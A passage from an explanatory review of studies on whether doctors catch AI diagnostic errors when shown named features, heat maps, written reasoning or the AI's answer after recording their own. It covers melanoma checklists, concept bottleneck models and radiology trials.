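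The model needs examples of people's answers to learn when a person is likely to be right. Pugnana and colleagues assume a single expert, but a mushroom app would have users ranging from mycologists to people who don't know what a volva is. *DeCoDe* (2025) warns that people differ in expertise and familiarity with a task, so treating them all as a safe fallback can make results worse. An app could first ask a new user about a few mushrooms whose features are already known, then weight her later answers by how accurate she was.

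Asking a direct question might also get answers from the third of users who never edit a feature on their own. But the simulated people always answered when the model asked, and a real forager could tap "no volva" without checking, just to see the mushroom's name.

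## Do doctors catch errors through intermediate findings?

Doctors who see an AI's findings or written reasons often trust it more and are sometimes more accurate, but few experiments show that they reject more of its wrong answers. Medicine is the closest professional test of checkable steps because doctors already diagnose by recognizing named features, so they should be better able to catch a wrong feature than lay people identifying sparrows.

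### Scoring a mole

Dermatologists examine moles through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that reveals patterns the naked eye misses. One way to judge these patterns is the seven-point checklist, which works like a multi-access key with weights. *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* gives the points, and *Cancer Diagnosis Using Deep Learning* describes the features:

| Feature | What the doctor looks for | Points |
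|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | mesh of lines, uneven in colour and thickness | 2 |
| Blue-white veil | blue blotches with a white haze | 2 |
| Atypical blood vessels | irregular dots or lines | 2 |
| Irregular streaks | lines spreading out at the edge | 1 |
| Irregular dots or globules | spots of uneven shape, colour and spacing | 1 |
| Irregular blotches | coloured areas with no regular shape | 1 |
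| Regression structures | pale, scar-like areas | 1 |

A score of 3 or more means melanoma, and a lower score means a nevus, or harmless mole. No single feature is enough to reach 3. A mole with a blue-white veil and irregular dots scores exactly 3, so a doctor who overlooks the dots would call it harmless. If the mole also had atypical vessels, it would score 5, and still score 3 if the doctor missed the veil.

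A separate seven-point checklist is for examining moles with the naked eye. It gives two points each for changes in size, shape or colour, and one each for signs such as bleeding or itching, according to *Melanoma Skin Cancer*. A single photograph cannot show that a mole has grown or itches, so an AI that receives only the photograph needs someone to supply that information.

### Named features for 116 clinicians

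Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested an AI that works much like the first checklist. It looks for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. This makes it a concept bottleneck model (CBM) with a very simple predictor. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 81%. An opaque classifier built on the same 2015 network design reached 80%, so naming the features did not visibly reduce accuracy here.

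In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases. In the first, they worked alone and had a balanced accuracy of 66.2%. In the second, they saw the AI's diagnosis. In the third, they also saw the features the AI had found, outlines of where it had found them, and its confidence. The table compares the last two phases. The clinicians' confidence and trust scores are averages calculated from the published figures for two groups of images, those on which the AI was more certain and those on which it was less certain.

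| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and features |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 10) | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Agreement with the AI, all images | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the AI's diagnosis made the clinicians significantly more accurate, but adding the features did not significantly improve their accuracy further. They agreed with wrong diagnoses slightly more often when they saw the features. That increase could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9), but the result is not evidence that named features helped them catch errors.

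Chanda and colleagues report that the features raised confidence by 12% and trust by 18%, but the averages in the table rose by less than 4%. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image. On that measure, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%, so scores that fluctuate without rising overall can appear to rise. The increases were statistically significant but small.

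One reason the features did so little may be that experts disagree about them. In the first phase, the clinicians chose features from the same list to explain their own diagnoses. The researchers measured how far two people's choices overlapped by doubling the number of shared features and dividing by the total number both had chosen. If one doctor picks three features and another picks two, with one in common, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average was only 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the AI. By this measure the AI was as good as a colleague, but a doctor who saw an unexpected feature could not easily tell a mistake from a difference of opinion. (Some of the disagreement may be about which features were worth mentioning.)

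The training labels may also be biased, because the dermatologists who marked the features already knew each diagnosis and may have seen what they expected to see. An AI trained on these labels may report a feature because the whole mole looks like a melanoma, much as a bird model can infer belly colour from the species.

### Where dermatologists looked

The same group had more success with a revised AI. In Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and later with its features as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain was significant but amounts to less than half an image per doctor. Accuracy rose for 34 of them and fell for 20. Since everyone saw the features second, practice may explain part of the gain.

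The researchers suggest several reasons why features helped this time. The AI was more accurate, the dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence and trust, and the screen showed only the AI's highest-confidence explanation. The last reason fits the finding that people check short lists more reliably than long ones.

The revised AI predicted the diagnosis and the features as two separate outputs so that it could learn from images without feature labels. It was therefore no longer a strict CBM, and the displayed features did not necessarily determine the diagnosis. If the features helped the dermatologists, they may have worked like a checklist, pointing to something worth examining.

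Eye trackers counted fixations, the moments when a reader's gaze rests on one spot. When dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis, they made 14.2 fixations per image if they agreed with it and 19.6 if they disagreed. When they also saw features, they made 16.7 and 22.7. The most dangerous case is therefore probably when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, since a doctor who agrees with the AI has little reason to keep looking. For images the AI got wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the phases with and without features.

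### Deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to decide whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each case included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, and about half the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how this changed:

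| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model, and even this could be chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations showed the biased model using irrelevant cues such as low bone density, but having this information on the screen did little to help the clinicians.

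This result applies only partly to named findings. With a heat map, the clinician has to guess what the model detected in the highlighted bone, whereas the words "low bone density, therefore heart failure" would be easier to reject. But a CBM for these patients would probably list only recognised signs, such as fluid in the lungs. A biased CBM might report fluid that was not there, and the clinician would have to check the X-ray itself to find the mistake. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether clinicians catch mistakes of this kind.

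Few other researchers have tested it either. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical images. Only six used explanations based on named concepts, while 37 used methods that score parts of the input, usually as heat maps. Thirty-three of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians.

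Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that researchers had deliberately made wrong. Both improvements came from designs meant to prompt doubt, one by adding friction to the decision and the other by presenting contrasting explanations.

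Doctors can also ignore an AI altogether. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received an accurate model's predictions with heat maps but did not change their diagnoses.

### Written reasons from language models

Language models can give doctors reasons in sentences that name findings, which are closer to the steps of an identification key than heat maps are. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. A control group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, a 2023 model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

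Radiologists given step-by-step reasons were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who got little more than an answer. The table shows how often radiologists followed the AI's top diagnosis. The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect AI explanations.

| Format | AI's own accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
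|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. That is true compared with the ranked list, but radiologists who saw reasons followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer. They did better than that group because they accepted right diagnoses more often and because their AI was more accurate. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasons no longer made a significant difference.

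The radiologists also do not seem to have relied much on the details of the reasoning. They accepted 94% of correct diagnoses when the step-by-step reasoning was faulty and 91% when it was sound. They may have recognised the disease from the scan and only skimmed the reasoning.

Displaying dangerous lookalikes in an app may not stop users from accepting a wrong first answer. In some cases, GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis below a wrong first choice, but radiologists still followed the first choice most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. The list justified each diagnosis but did not work through the case, so a list that included how to rule out each alternative might work better. The comparison between formats is less exact because the AI made errors on different cases in each format.

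*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* likewise found that seeing a model's reasoning gave doctors little protection against its errors. Lists of possible diagnoses from newer language models helped less experienced physicians. Biased answers markedly reduced this benefit, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. The models used only written admission records. Software of that kind could fall under the FDA exemption for advice whose basis a doctor can review, so it matters whether that review catches errors.

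*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites some contrary evidence. In one study, clinicians who were given explanations did better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But that measure combines the two abilities, so it could improve even if clinicians caught no more errors.

Doctors' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations are safe. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians. The physicians gave the highest ratings to a written report combined with a box marking the relevant part of the image. Across all the types of explanation tested, half the participants trusted false diagnoses.

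### Does experience protect doctors?

Experience helps doctors to resist wrong advice, but it does not make them immune. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of the mammograms correctly:

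| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment does not show how often such mistakes happen in practice, because an AI that is wrong 30% of the time would be a poor product. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists who used a real AI found more cancers than those who did not. An AI that strongly influences doctors can be useful if it is usually right, but those doctors are then a weak safeguard when it is wrong.

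It is less clear whether experienced doctors benefit more from named features. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians who used dermoscopy most gained slightly more from seeing the features, and accuracy fell most among those who rarely used dermoscopy. The 2025 study found no such link, perhaps because it measured years of practice instead of how often people used dermoscopy. In Furby and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who left a CBM's features unedited agreed with the model more often than it was right, so expertise alone did not keep them from accepting some of its errors.

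Individual differences may matter as much as seniority. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, explanations did not significantly change clinicians' reliance on a model or their trust in it. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some cases and less confident about others, while the confidence of the rest changed little. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that the most consistent influences were whether the AI was right and what the clinician already thought of AI. Explanations and expertise had less consistent effects.

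### Recording findings before seeing the AI's answer

A hospital can also choose when to show doctors the AI's answer. If a doctor has to record her own findings before seeing the AI's, the AI cannot influence that record. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of this timing with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start. The other eight recorded their own first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

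The table gives their accuracy on the findings that experts were least likely to disagree about:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's findings from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Recorded their own findings first | 94% | 66% |

Recording first seems to have made the radiologists slightly better at resisting the AI's wrong findings and slightly worse at using its correct ones, although these differences are uncertain with so few people. If the figures were exact and every mistake mattered equally, recording first would help overall only if the AI was wrong on more than a third of findings, and it was wrong on about 6%. Where missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm, missed findings matter most, but the two groups missed almost the same share overall, 16% and 17%.

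Radiologists who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's took no measurable extra time. Their median was 139 seconds per image, compared with 152 for the other group, and the averages were almost the same. One reason may be that they hardly reconsidered their answers. After seeing the AI's findings, they changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording first protected them from the AI's mistakes partly because they ignored the AI, even though it was more accurate than they were.

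Doctors seem to make more use of a second opinion when software compares it with their own. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, in which a language model summarised where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. Clinicians without AI scored 75%, those who gave their own assessment first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but those who saw the AI's assessment first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians had more to gain by accepting its answers than by rejecting them.

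Doctors may abandon a correct answer after seeing an AI's suggestion, even if they answered independently first. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians diagnosed patients before seeing an AI's suggestions, and some then replaced correct diagnoses with the AI's wrong ones. The doctor's first answer is also not always a good fallback. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of their decisions on complex sepsis cases.

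If a doctor's first record lists "no blue-white veil" but the AI reports one, the hospital's software could send the image to a second dermatologist instead of relying on the first doctor to change her mind. The second dermatologist would have a specific finding to check. This would not help when the doctor and the AI misread the same feature, and each disagreement would take up a colleague's time.
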